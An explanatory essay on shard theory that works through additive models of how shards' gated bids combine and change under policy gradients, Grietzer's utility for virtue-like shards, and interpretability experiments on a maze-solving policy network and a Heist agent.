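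In 2019, Xue Bin Peng and colleagues introduced multiplicative compositional policies, which apply this principle to controlling simulated bodies. Several basic policies, called primitives, each output a probability distribution over movements, and a gating network sets the weight of each primitive at every moment. The researchers first train the primitives to imitate recorded motions. For a new task, such as dribbling a ball, they keep the primitives and train a new gating network. Multiplying the distributions lets several primitives shape one movement, since a primitive with a narrow distribution for the legs and a wide one for the arms mostly affects the legs. But the researchers built the gates into the network and chose the number of primitives.

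Two other ways of combining shards give different results. The agent could average the shards' separate policies, weighting each by its share of the total gate, or it could follow whichever shard has the strongest gated bid. The table gives the baby's probability of going for the juice under each rule.

| | Add gated bids | Average the policies | Strongest gated bid wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice visible | 0.88 | 0.67 | 1 |
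| Juice hidden | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0 |

These differences are hard to interpret by themselves, because averaging could also produce 0.88 with other gates and bids. The rules differ more clearly in how they treat compromises. Suppose the baby can also carry the juice to the adult, both gates are 1, and each shard bids 2 for this option. The juice-shard still bids 3 for having the juice alone, and no other bid is higher than 2. Adding the bids gives the compromise a total of 4 and a probability of 0.67. Averaging gives it a probability of 0.36, slightly less than having the juice alone, and under the third rule she never chooses it.

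Adding bids also lets one shard veto an action. If a barking dog stands next to the visible juice and a fear-shard with a gate of 1 bids −6 for going there, the probability of choosing the juice falls from 0.88 to 0.02. With averaging, it falls to 0.41, because the fear-shard controls only its own share of the choice.

The two rules also differ when a situation makes every shard more active. If both gates double while the juice is visible, adding the bids raises the baby's probability of choosing it from 0.88 to 0.98. Averaging leaves the probability at 0.67, because neither shard's share has changed. An experimenter who could excite two shards equally could test the rules against each other this way.

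A small model that Chan had included in a footnote is a case of averaging. Each shard has one logit, and a softmax over these logits gives the probability that the agent follows each shard's advice. If training keeps raising the logits of some shards, the probability of following the others falls toward zero. Chan used the model to illustrate how shards might lose influence. It has no gates that vary with context.

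### How a reward changes a gate

The additive model makes it possible to calculate what a policy-gradient update does to a shard. The log probability of an action is its logit minus the logarithm of the sum in the softmax. Differentiating this with respect to shard i's gate gives

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(a\mid s)}{\partial g_i(s)} = b_i(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\,b_i(s,a')$$

The first term on the right is the shard's bid for the action the agent took. The second is the shard's average bid across all actions, weighted by how likely each action was. Rewarding an action therefore raises the gates of shards that bid more for it than their average, and lowers the gates of shards that bid less.

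Suppose the juice is hidden, and the baby happens to look for it and receives a reward of 1. The juice-shard bid 3 for looking, and its average bid was 0.40 × 3, or 1.2, so its derivative is 1.8. The adult-shard bid 0 for looking, and its average bid was also about 1.2, so its derivative is about −1.2. With a step size of 0.1, the juice-shard's gate rises from 0.2 to 0.38 and the adult-shard's gate falls from 0.5 to 0.38. The next time the baby is in this context, her probability of looking for the juice is 0.59 instead of 0.40.

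The same reward has a smaller effect when the juice is visible, because she was already likely to choose it. The juice-shard's gate rises by only 0.04, and her probability of choosing the juice goes from 0.88 to 0.90.

A step size of 1 would have pushed the adult-shard's gate to −0.7 in the first case, and the shard would have driven her away from the adult. A modeler can prevent this by computing each gate with a function that is never negative.

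Rewarding a shard's favorite action is not always enough to raise its gate in the long run. If the adult also gave the baby a reward of 1, each visit to the adult would lower the juice-shard's gate. These decreases would be rarer than the increases when the juice is visible, but larger, and on average they would cancel exactly. In general, the expected change in a gate is proportional to the covariance between the reward and the shard's bids:

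$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta g_i(s)] \;\propto\; \mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\bigl(R(s,a),\,b_i(s,a)\bigr)$$

A shard thus becomes more active in contexts where the actions it bids for lead to more reward than the alternatives. This is more precise than the usual statement that shards become active in contexts where they have led to reward.

The calculation so far treats each context as having its own gate, whereas a network computes its gates from features that many contexts share. Suppose a gate is a weighted sum of features x, and training changes the weights. After a reward in context s, the gate in another context s′ changes by

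$$\Delta g_i(s')=\eta\,R\,\Bigl[b_i(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\,b_i(s,a')\Bigr]\sum_k x_k(s)\,x_k(s')$$

where η is the step size. The last sum measures how much the contexts have in common. If the baby was hungry and in the kitchen when she found the juice, the shard's gate rises half as much for being hungry in the garden. It does not change for being in the garden when she is full.

Lang cites the essay *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) for a fuller account of bidding. It proposes that circuits activate according to how similar the current state is to states that led to reward, an idea that the formula makes precise.

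The derivative does not contain the gate itself, so a reward can raise the gate of a completely inactive shard, as long as the shard would have bid for the rewarded action. This does not fit Pope and Turner's account, in which credit assignment strengthens the computations that led to the reward, because an inactive shard did not contribute to it. The shard's bids fit their account better. The derivative for a bid is proportional to the gate, so an inactive shard's bids stay the same. In many real networks, a unit that is fully off outputs zero, and still does after a tiny change to its weights. A gate built from such a unit would not learn while it was off, which would bring the model closer to their account.

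The calculation assumes that there are separate shards and shows how their influence would change, but it doesn't explain why there should be any.

### What the model takes for granted

*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* identifies two empirical assumptions behind this kind of model: that a network mostly computes by weighing possible behaviors, and that the circuits behind these behaviors are fairly separate.

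Either could be false. A network might have several "perceptual shards" that interpret its situation differently. For example, one part of the baby's brain might treat a pouch as full and another might treat it as empty. The brain would settle on one interpretation and take the action that went with it, so no shards would bid for rival actions. Alternatively, the network might be one big circuit, in which every reward adjusts everything at once and slightly changes the probabilities of all actions.

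The essay's evidence is mixed. In Inception V1, an image-recognition network, curve detectors feed into fur detectors and then dog detectors, and the later detectors depend on many earlier ones. Researchers had found more separable circuits in transformers, perhaps because a transformer's layers add their outputs to a running total. These networks were not agents trained by policy gradients, and the essay notes that in 2022 there were almost no studies of large networks of that kind.

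The essay also assumes that training stores behaviors that worked before. The additive model would not describe an agent that calculated its best action from scratch each time, because such an agent would not need stored behaviors.

Lang's version further assumes that shards do not interfere with each other before the last layer. But some shard theorists speak of coalitions, and the essay suggests that these could arise if early parts of one shard's circuit also activated another's. We can write this for two shards by adding a fraction c of each gate to the other:

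$$g_A=h_A+c\,g_B,\qquad g_B=h_B+c\,g_A$$

Here h is the activation that each shard receives directly from the context. If c is 0.5 and the context activates only shard A, with an h of 1, the gates settle at 1.33 for A and 0.67 for B. Shard B then influences behavior in a context that does not directly activate it. As c gets closer to 1, the two gates become nearly equal whatever the context, and there is less reason to call them two shards. The essay also suggests that such shards might eventually merge.

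### Bids for plans

In the simple model, the baby makes a new choice at every step. If the juice is four steps away and her probability of heading for it stays at 0.88, she will take all four steps without turning toward the adult only 60% of the time. Pope and Turner's account avoids much of this dithering by having shards bid for whole plans, using the world model's predictions. One way to write this is

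$$z(s,p)=\sum_i g_i(s)\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[v_i(\text{outcome})\mid s,p\bigr]$$

where p is a plan, v is how strongly shard i favors an outcome, and the world model supplies the probabilities of the outcomes. Lang explains that a shard "likes" the states that define the type of reinforcement event its computations steer toward. For the juice-shard, these would be states in which the baby is drinking juice.

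Suppose the juice-shard gives drinking juice a value of 3 and has a gate of 1, while the adult-shard gives company a value of 2 and has a gate of 0.5. An older child could open the fridge, which she thinks has a 90% chance of containing juice, or ask the adult, who she thinks has a 50% chance of giving her juice. Opening the fridge gets a bid of 2.7 from the juice-shard. Asking gets 1.5 from the juice-shard and 1 from the adult-shard, for a total of 2.5. She opens the fridge with a probability of 0.55. If she then learns that the fridge is empty, the probability drops to 0.08, even though no reward has changed either shard.

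Unlike the simple model, this model distinguishes value shards from reflexes. It predicts that new information about outcomes will change behavior immediately.

The model leaves out how plans are generated. Chan thought that shards influence a planner in ways that have worked before, which may not involve rating plans. If bringing up a memory of juice has often led the planner to choose plans with juice, reinforcement will strengthen the juice-shard's tendency to bring up that memory. If the memory has never come up during planning, the shard is no more likely to bring it up than to make any other random move. An agent could therefore miss an excellent plan because none of its shards had learned to bring it to mind, and the formula for rating plans would not predict this.

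One commenter suggested a design that would allow for such influences. In this design, a large network has one output for predictions and another for actions, including internal actions such as choosing what to think about next. The shards are circuits that feed into the action output. They bid for thoughts in the same way that they bid for movements, so the additive model could cover both.

Lang considers the planning story much less formalized than the story about adding log probabilities. He suspects that it fits systems such as EfficientZero, which learns a model of its environment, better than it fits simple policy-gradient agents. But he notes that EfficientZero seems to search for actions with a high predicted value. Such a system would therefore resemble the planning story in having a world model, but differ from it in judging actions by a single predicted value.

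### Bidding power and doughnuts

*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* is an early attempt to attach numbers to gates. It imagines an agent with two shards, one that likes doughnuts, called Fatman, and one that likes being thin, called Littleboy. Each has a certain amount of bidding power in each context:

| Context | Fatman | Littleboy |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
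| Doughnut in the next room | 5 | 1 |
| Mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |
| Unremarkable room | 1 | 1 |

Several contexts can apply at once, and the framework doesn't specify how their bids combine. With one doughnut in the room and another next door, Fatman has 15 bids if the bids are added and 50 if they are multiplied. If there is also a mirror, adding gives Fatman 16 bids and Littleboy 12, while multiplying gives them 50 and 10. If each shard's chance of winning were proportional to its bids, the probability of eating a doughnut would be 57% with addition and 83% with multiplication.

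It is also unclear how much a second doughnut in the same room should count. Under the framework, each additional doughnut probably adds less, but experiments would have to determine the exact rule.

The proposed experiment uses a grid of squares that may contain doughnuts or mirrors. The agent can move in four directions or eat. It receives 1 point for eating a doughnut but loses 10 points several steps later, and it gets half a point for avoiding a room with a doughnut when it has the chance. It earns nothing for a doughnut it eats soon after looking in a mirror.

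Whether this would produce a Fatman depends on the training algorithm. If every move in an episode receives credit for the episode's total reward, eating a doughnut contributes −9, and training will discourage it. If the algorithm halves the weight of a reward for each step of delay, and the penalty comes four steps later, eating contributes 1 − 0.625, or 0.375, and training will encourage it. The framework's reward function is admittedly a rough guess, and researchers would do better to find one that reliably produces shards they have chosen in advance.

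The most useful part of the proposal is its account of what would count against a shard model. For an agent that looks for cheese in a maze, a researcher might propose one shard for the cheese and one for the top-right corner, with bids that depend on contexts such as the distance to the cheese. The model fails if no consistent rule for turning contexts into bids predicts the agent's moves, or if the rule is no shorter than a list of the agent's move in every situation.

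The second condition can be hard to meet. If 20 features of a room can each be present or absent, there are 1,048,576 possible rooms, while a table of bidding power for two shards and 20 features has only 40 numbers. A table that predicted the agent's behavior in most of these rooms would be informative, but it would not establish that the agent contains two shards, because a single formula that weights each feature might predict that behavior just as well.

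One commenter asked what would stop someone from explaining any behavior by saying that a shard had bid for it. The commenter suggested an answer, that shards are supposed to be fairly farsighted, like standard expected utility maximizers, and someone replied, "Basically, yes." This answer does not work for the simple shards that Pope and Turner compare to thermostats. Fixing the table before watching the agent would be a better safeguard, since it works no matter how farsighted the shards are.

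The framework leaves out most of the game theory. Udell suggested that interesting human behavior results from shards negotiating, forming coalitions and preventing rivals from becoming active. The framework allows for shards that know each other's plans and can make binding commitments, but it has no rule for how one shard should respond to another. It also does not specify whether bidding on one choice leaves a shard with less to bid on the next. If so, a shard might save its bids for important decisions, which the additive model could not represent without some record of earlier choices.

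### Grietzer's two utilities

Peli Grietzer, a literary scholar who also writes about AI alignment, proposed a definition of what a single shard favors. He developed it while considering whether AI systems could have something like virtues. It begins with a quality x, such as honesty, and rates each action by how much of that quality it has. The utility that the shard assigns to an action has two parts:

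$$U(a)=f\bigl(x(a)\bigr)+h\bigl(\mathbb{E}[X_{\text{future}}\mid a]\bigr)$$

The function f depends on the quality of the action itself, while h depends on the total amount of that quality expected in the agent's later actions. Both functions are bounded, with tighter limits on h.

Suppose f ranges from 0 to 10 and h from 0 to 3, and a friend asks a woman what she thinks of his poem. She has three options:

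- **A blunt answer** is completely honest, for an f of 10, but it damages a friendship in which the two speak openly, for an h of 1. The total is 11.
- **A tactful answer** is slightly less honest, for an f of 9, and preserves the friendship, for an h of 3. The total is 12.
- **A lie** has an f of 0. Even with the highest possible h, the total is 3.

The shard favors the tactful answer. It accepts a small loss of honesty now for a large gain later, but no gain could make up for the lie, because h can never exceed 3. An agent that maximized the total honesty of its actions would lie if that led to enough honesty later.

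The definition describes a motive that looks ahead without treating the present action as merely a means to an end. It could supply the bids in the additive model, but it has no gate for context and does not cover how several shards combine.

Grietzer expects shards of this form to be natural and robust only if the quality is "self-promoting", meaning that actions with more of the quality reliably lead to a higher total of it across later actions. One commenter connected this with Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just acts and brave by doing brave ones.

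The additive model provides one mechanism for this. When the baby looked for the hidden juice and found it, the reward made her more likely to look again. A participant in another discussion of shard theory drew a similar contrast between "drink juice" and "don't kill humans". Bids for juice tend to lead to further situations in which the juice-shard is active and gets reinforced, but there is no particular reason for bids against killing to lead to situations that activate the shard behind them again.

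Even the juice example depends on the time scale. A baby who has just finished a pouch is full, so she is less likely to drink in the next few minutes, though she may drink more over the following months. Grietzer's definition refers to the total in future actions but does not specify how far into the future to count.

Another commenter argued that the definition was not formal because it did not rest on axioms, physical constants or measurements. That standard is too strict for a model of motivation, but the definition requires someone to specify how to rate actions. If a researcher could choose the ratings after watching an agent, the definition would fit any behavior, just as an unrestricted utility function does.

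The definition can be tested if the ratings are fixed in advance. A researcher could rate answers by whether they are true, then offer an agent more and more opportunities for future honesty in exchange for one lie. An agent controlled by Grietzer's honesty shard would refuse every offer, while an agent that maximized its total honesty would eventually accept.

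## Tests for a shard and the maze-solving network

Doughnut shards and honesty shards are so far only models. To find out whether a trained network contains anything like them, researchers need tests that a component of the network could fail. The definitions of a shard suggest five such tests.

| Test | What to check | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The component is active in some situations and not in others | Correlational, unless the researcher changes the situation |
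| Influence | Changing the component changes the agent's behavior | Causal |
| Outcome | The change is toward or away from one outcome | Causal |
| Selectivity | The agent's other abilities survive the change | Causal |
| History | The component is most active in situations like those in which rewards strengthened it | Correlational, unless the researcher also varies the training |

Passing the influence test alone would be weak evidence that something is a shard. For example, switching off a network's wall detectors would change how a mouse moves through a maze, but the mouse would walk into walls instead of heading toward or away from anything in particular. The outcome and selectivity tests exclude such detectors.

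The outcome test also requires several maze layouts. If strengthening a component makes the mouse go left in one maze and right in another, and both moves lead to cheese, then the component steers the mouse toward cheese rather than in a fixed direction.

The history test matters only for Pope and Turner's historical wording.

### A mouse trained near one corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues made the first serious attempt to find shards in a trained network. Turner supervised the project. The team took the network from Langosco and colleagues, who had repeated their CoinRun experiment with a mouse in a maze. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner and earns 10 points for reaching the cheese.

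Langosco and colleagues trained 15 such networks. They trained one with the cheese always in the top-right square, the next with it somewhere in the top-right 2×2 squares, and so on up to 15×15. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the 5×5 network. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small grids of weights to every part of an image. It takes the whole maze as input at every step and has no memory. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct path between any two squares.

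By the end of training, the mouse reached the cheese in nearly every episode. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and went to the top-right corner. Occasionally it went to neither. In one maze it settled well below the corner, so "wants cheese and wants the corner" does not fully describe its behavior.

To find out what the choice depends on, the researchers looked at mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. They sampled 10,000 mazes and discarded any that had no decision square or had cheese in the training region, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often.

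A logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no result from several variables, was right 82.4% of the time. It used three distances, and the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of them was larger:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

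The distance to the corner was the most informative. Leaving it out lowered accuracy to 75.9%, whereas leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. In one maze, the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it did not make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner.

The straight-line distance to the cheese is theoretically more interesting because an agent that cared only about getting cheese soon would count steps and ignore how close the cheese looked through a wall. Before the project, Turner had used shard theory to predict that visual closeness would matter even after accounting for the number of steps. The regression weakly supports his prediction. The effect disappeared in some analyses of a second set of 10,000 mazes. In similar regressions for 13 of the networks, more steps always made cheese-seeking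 less likely, but a greater straight-line distance did so for only nine.

These statistics are correlational, and the distances are correlated with each other. The researchers also edited some mazes by hand to lengthen the path to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances. The mouse became far less likely to pursue the cheese, which is causal evidence that the number of steps matters.

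### Channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations. The researchers looked through these channels and found eleven whose pattern moved when they moved the cheese. Channel 55, for example, has positive values where the cheese is and negative values elsewhere.

Grietzer first set channel 55 to zero and examined the mouse's behavior in dozens of mazes. According to the team's earlier forum essay, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), this slightly but reliably weakened the mouse's attraction to the cheese and had no other effect on its behavior.

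The team then used activation patching to test whether the eleven channels affect behavior only by carrying the cheese's location. They replaced the channels' activations with those from a second maze and checked whether the most probable move at the decision square changed.

If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, however different the walls are, but it should often make a difference when the locations differ. Across 200 mazes, the most probable move changed in 11% of cases when the locations matched and in 40% when they did not. The channels therefore affect the mouse's choice largely, but not entirely, through the cheese's location.

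A second measure gave a weaker result. It averaged the change in the mouse's move probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes:

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Turner had expected a larger difference. An average over all squares is a poor measure of a choice between two goals, because on most squares the mouse has only one sensible way forward, whichever goal it pursues. But the 0.88% is hard to explain if the channels carry only the cheese's location. The researchers suspect they happened to pick channels with an unusually large effect on behavior.

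### Subtracting the cheese

The researchers also tried to weaken the pull of the cheese using all 32,768 activations in the layer. They ran the network on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse at the start both times. The difference between the two sets of activations is the "cheese vector". They then subtracted this vector from the layer's activations at every step the mouse took.

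On the starting square, subtracting the cheese vector restores the activations the network would have had without the cheese. The other squares are more informative because this is not guaranteed there. In 100 mazes, the median probability of choosing the path to the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the mouse usually went toward the top right instead. Adding random numbers of a similar size made its movements somewhat incoherent, so the cheese vector's effect did not come only from disturbing the network.

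Two results count against the team's first idea, that the vector might represent a general motivation to seek cheese. Adding the vector did not make the mouse more eager for cheese, and a vector from one maze usually had no effect in another unless the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector stops the network from seeing cheese at one location. In many mazes, the mouse behaved exactly as if there were no cheese, but in a few it did not.

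The researchers also made a corner vector by comparing a maze with an edited version whose open squares reached farther into the top right. Adding this vector drew the mouse toward the corner, but subtracting it did not push the mouse away. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced the effects of both changes. This is some evidence that the two influences are fairly separate, as the additive model of bidding assumes.

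### Moving the target

In one experiment, the researchers set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and let the rest of the network run normally. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation's position in the channel.

To measure how well this works, they removed the cheese and calculated a score for every open square as a target:

$$P_{\text{path}}=\sqrt[t]{\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

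Here t is the number of steps on the direct path from the start to the target, and the product multiplies the probabilities of the correct moves. The root makes the score a kind of average probability per step, so long and short paths can be compared. In 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when the researchers changed channel 55 and 0.695 when they set one square in each of the eleven channels to +1.0.

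These numbers are not success rates. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would take all ten without a mistake only 1.3% of the time. Its chance of arriving is higher because it could still get there after some wrong turns, but the score isn't enough to calculate how much higher. When asked about the largest mazes, one of the researchers guessed, without having run the numbers, that the method would work about 50% of the time for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom-right.

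Retargeting raises the score for squares at every distance from the route between the start and the top-right corner, but the scores fall as the distance grows. Putting real cheese on the target square works better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

### A belief about the cheese or a desire for it?

A commenter on the forum essay asked why the researchers described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. Changing that belief would send the mouse somewhere else but leave its desire the same, just as someone who hears that the juice is in the garage will look there without wanting it any more or less.

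All the experiments on the eleven channels are compatible with this. The swaps and the +5.5 edit would give the mouse a false belief about where the cheese is, and setting channel 55 to zero would weaken the belief. The cheese vector seems to work by hiding the cheese. Another commenter pointed out that subtracting the cheese from an image's pixels would erase it from the picture, and expected the same subtraction to work in later layers while the network was still decoding the image. On this view, the mouse has started planning by the layer where the subtraction stops working.

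The researchers gave two replies:

- **Different channels have different effects.** Each channel seems to start a computation that encourages the mouse to seek cheese under slightly different conditions. Changing channel 42, for example, affects behavior only in certain parts of the maze, whereas channel 55 has a broader effect. A channel can therefore be seen as the gate to one of several cheese-seeking computations.
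- **A motivation has to consist of parts that are not motivations.** "Cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the network's computation that draws the mouse to a place, where that place follows the cheese. Channel 55 belongs to this computation, so changing it changes part of the motivation. Taken by itself, any part of a motivation will look like a mere mechanism.

The commenter accepted that motivations consist of simpler operations, but said editing beliefs would be a poor way to control a more capable agent. An agent with complicated plans might respond to a false belief in many ways, and no simple edit to its beliefs would make it pet all the cats it could find. The commenter would reserve the word "values" for parts that allow this kind of control. One of the researchers agreed that such control was not practical, and said the main aim was to understand how learned motivations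 are structured.

The objection is right about channel 55 itself, since the evidence shows only that it supplies a location. The second reply is right that a shard for cheese would include such a channel along with whatever makes the network move toward the location. But the researchers did not isolate that other part, which is the one that would distinguish a mouse that seeks cheese from one that flees it.

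### An experiment that could separate them

The maze network uses the cheese's location for only one purpose, so its behavior fits both descriptions. Researchers could train a new mouse that needs its belief about the cheese's location for two purposes. Suppose each maze has a lamp. When the lamp is green, reaching the cheese earns 10 points. When it is red, reaching the cheese takes away 10 points, and the mouse has to reach an exit instead. These mazes would need loops so that the mouse could walk around the cheese.

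After training, the researchers would change one component at a time:

| Change | Green lamp | Red lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Make a belief point to an empty square | The mouse goes to the empty square | The mouse avoids the empty square and may walk into the real cheese |
| Weaken a desire for cheese | The mouse no longer seeks the cheese | The mouse still avoids the cheese |

Probes could provide a second check. Arghal and colleagues used them to read a language model's map of its surroundings, so they could judge its moves against its beliefs rather than the true layout. In the lamp experiment, if the researchers changed a belief, the output of a probe on the layers after the edit should put the cheese in the wrong place. If they changed a desire, it should still put the cheese in the right place.

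The result would be harder to interpret if the network had separate records of the cheese's location for seeking and avoiding it, because weakening the first record would look the same as weakening a desire. The maze network could easily have separate records, since at least eleven of its channels track the cheese. A record that served only to guide the mouse to the cheese could reasonably count as part of a cheese-shard, which would make the second reply largely correct.

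### Channels that point the way

Later in 2023, another researcher looked near the end of the network for the source of the wrong goal. The researcher compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the path to the cheese went up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer responded very differently to the two. In these and other mazes, the sum of its activations was high when the mouse should go up to reach the cheese. Other channels corresponded to other directions, such as channel 73 to "right".

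These signals almost always pointed to the cheese when it was in the top-right 5×5 squares. When it was elsewhere, they often pointed to the corner instead, and the mouse still followed them. In a sample of decision squares where channel 73 was high, the mouse went right 98% of the time, but the cheese was on the right only 33% of the time.

The researcher then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where moving up is usually a mistake. The mouse reached the cheese in 52% of the mazes, compared with 40% before. This is causal evidence that the channel pushes the mouse upward and that this sometimes keeps it from the cheese.

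The study suggests that the last layers add up the pushes for each direction without distinguishing those that lead to cheese from those that lead to the corner, which is broadly similar to shards bidding for actions. But channel 121 is not itself a shard for cheese or for the corner. It can take the mouse to either, so it fails the outcome test even though it passes the influence test. It is more like a skill that several shards could use, and a shard for the corner would have to include whatever activates the channel in the wrong mazes.

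Nobody has traced the whole path from the cheese-tracking channels to the direction channels. The researcher guessed that the mouse first learned to go to the corner, then learned to go to the cheese, and that training ended before it had completely lost the first goal. Examining the network at several points in training could test this.

### Is the network a fair test?

The network in these studies may be too weak to be informative. A commenter on the team's statistical analysis predicted that a stronger agent, or one trained slightly differently, would simply find the cheese. The commenter offered an even bet that DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, would reach the cheese in over 90% of test mazes.

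The researchers replied that the network was strong enough for its task. It reached the cheese in nearly every training episode, and so did a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer. Mini also trained new networks of the same design, and they behaved similarly. These results are a good answer to the criticism that the network was undertrained. The criticism that its training was too narrow is harder to answer, because Langosco and colleagues found that the mouse stopped relying on location once the cheese region was large enough, though even the 15×15 network sometimes went to the corner. If broader training usually leaves only one goal, the 5×5 network may be an unusual case, but it would still show that a network can have more than one goal.

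The edits may also be too large to show how the later layers normally work. Channel 55 usually has a value of about 0.6 where the cheese is. The researchers used +5.5, about nine times as high, because it worked well in one maze, and the later layers may respond differently to such an unfamiliar input.

This objection applies less to the swaps between mazes, because every value comes from the network's own activity. But the swaps still combine channels from two mazes, and the mismatch could disturb the network. This may partly explain why 11% of moves changed when the cheese was in the same place. Subtracting 11 from 40 gives a rough estimate of 29 percentage points for the effect of the cheese's location.

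### Scoring the network

When a commenter asked what the study had to do with shard theory, one of the researchers answered that they had looked for shards and thought they had found them. The eleven cheese-tracking channels, together with the behavior they affect, do fairly well on the five tests:

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Mixed | The mouse's pursuit of cheese depends on context, but the channels track cheese even where the mouse ignores it |
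| Influence | Pass | Swapping the channels often changes the mouse's choice |
| Outcome | Partial pass | Edits draw the mouse to the marked place, but less reliably far from its usual route |
| Selectivity | Probable pass | The mouse still finds its way through mazes, but the researchers judged this mostly by eye |
| History | Partial pass | Cheese is most attractive near the corner where it earned rewards |

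The result for context is the most useful guide to where to look next. If channel 55 marks the cheese wherever it is in the maze but the mouse only sometimes goes there, the channel's activity is probably not the gate in the additive model. The gate must then depend on other channels or on something later in the network. Finding it would also help answer the objection about belief and desire.

A comparison between training runs shows that what the mouse pursues depends on where it earned rewards in training, as shard theory predicts. The networks that had found cheese only in the top-right square or the top-right 2×2 squares did not pursue it outside the 5×5 region, while the 13 others sometimes did.

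One of the researchers also argued that the 5×5 network is evidence against the view that training selects a single goal that earns the most reward. Reaching the top-right region was not enough to earn the reward in training, because the mouse still had to find the cheese among up to 25 squares. Yet the trained mouse sometimes goes to the corner instead of the cheese. Another commenter doubted that anyone held such a strong version of the view.

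The regressions went against a more detailed prediction. If a shard is most active in contexts like those in which it earned rewards, closeness to the corner should matter less to a mouse that found cheese all over a 15×15 region than to one that found it only in a 5×5 region. But the coefficient for this distance was −1.28 for the 5×5 network and −1.73 for the 15×15 network, a stronger effect for the 15×15 network. Mini and colleagues warn that the sizes of their coefficients are unreliable, and each of these regressions used only about 550 mazes, so this is not strong evidence against the theory. A better test would put the cheese at the same set of locations for every network and compare how often each one goes to it.

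## Where one shard ends and another begins

The maze researchers treated eleven cheese-tracking channels as a group, but they also suggested that each channel starts its own cheese-seeking computation. The mouse could therefore have one shard for cheese or eleven. There are at least four ways to decide:

| Way of counting | Two computations belong to the same shard if… | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
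| History | similar reinforcement events strengthened them | "Similar" needs a measure |
| Outcome | they steer toward the same outcome | Outcomes can be described broadly or narrowly |
| Location | they are in the same part of the network | One part can serve several goals |
| Joint effect | changing them together alters one kind of behavior and leaves the rest intact | Several groupings can pass |

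These criteria can divide the same child's shards differently. Suppose a girl drinks juice at home because it is sweet and at school because her friends drink it. Dividing by history gives two shards, because different rewards strengthened the two tendencies. Dividing by outcome gives one, because both tendencies lead to juice. Dividing by location gives two overlapping shards if both tendencies use the same circuit for opening a pouch. Dividing by joint effect gives two if switching off her response to sweetness would stop her drinking juice at home but not at school.

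### Similar events

Pope and Turner's definition counts by history, but any measure of similarity involves choices. Suppose we describe each of a baby's rewards by the drink, the container and the room:

- **A:** juice, pouch, kitchen
- **B:** juice, cup, kitchen
- **C:** milk, cup, kitchen

Suppose two events are similar when they share at least two features. Then A is similar to B and B is similar to C, but A is not similar to C. The computations that A and B strengthened therefore belong together, as do those that B and C strengthened, but those from A and C do not. We could put all three sets of computations in one shard because B is similar to both A and C, but a long enough chain of similar events could connect almost any two events. Requiring every pair of events behind a shard to be similar would avoid this, but the computations from B could then go with those from either A or C.

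The grouping also depends on which features we choose. If we ignored the drink, B and C would be identical. If we described the events only by the taste of sugar, a biscuit might belong with the juice.

In *Shard Theory*, Udell describes typical shards as chains of many subshards. The crying and the reaching in his lollipop example would therefore belong to one shard. Grouping subshards by chain avoids comparing events, but chains branch. Walking to the kitchen can lead to juice, biscuits or a parent, so following every link would put much of the child's behavior into a single shard.

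### Shared outcomes

Counting shards by outcome works well for the baby's juice-shard, since reaching for a pouch and turning around for one both end in juice. It works badly for larger shards such as a family-shard, whose subshards, Turner says, mostly do not steer toward the same future. The subshard for a happy family and the subshard for making one's mother proud could favor different careers. Counting by outcome would therefore split the family-shard into many pieces, although Turner treats it as one.

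The number of shards also depends on how finely we describe outcomes. One commenter imagined an agent with thousands of subshards, including some for diamonds, gems, shiny objects, seeing diamonds and knowing that a diamond is near. These overlap heavily, so they would all favor the same action in a room with one diamond and nothing else that shines. To tell them apart, we would have to offer the agent something like glass, a photograph of a diamond or a diamond in a closed box.

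### One set of channels for four targets

A study that University of Cape Town researchers posted in 2026, based on a master's thesis, found that an agent can use the same channels for several targets. This makes it harder to separate shards by location, although location seems more objective because a network's channels and layers exist whether or not anyone interprets them.

The agent played Heist, a maze game in which it collects up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red) to open locks on the way to a gem. Its network had five convolutional layers, compared with 15 in the cheese network. The researchers recorded the agent's path through a T-shaped maze. At every step, they swapped the object at the end of the path to compare the network's responses to each key and the gem, with everything else unchanged.

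They expected to find separate channels for separate targets, like the cheese channels. Instead, the same channels responded to all four objects, and how strongly they activated depended on which object was there. As the agent moved, a channel's average activation rose and fell in almost the same way for each object, but at a different level. The correlations between these patterns averaged 0.956 in the third convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fourth.

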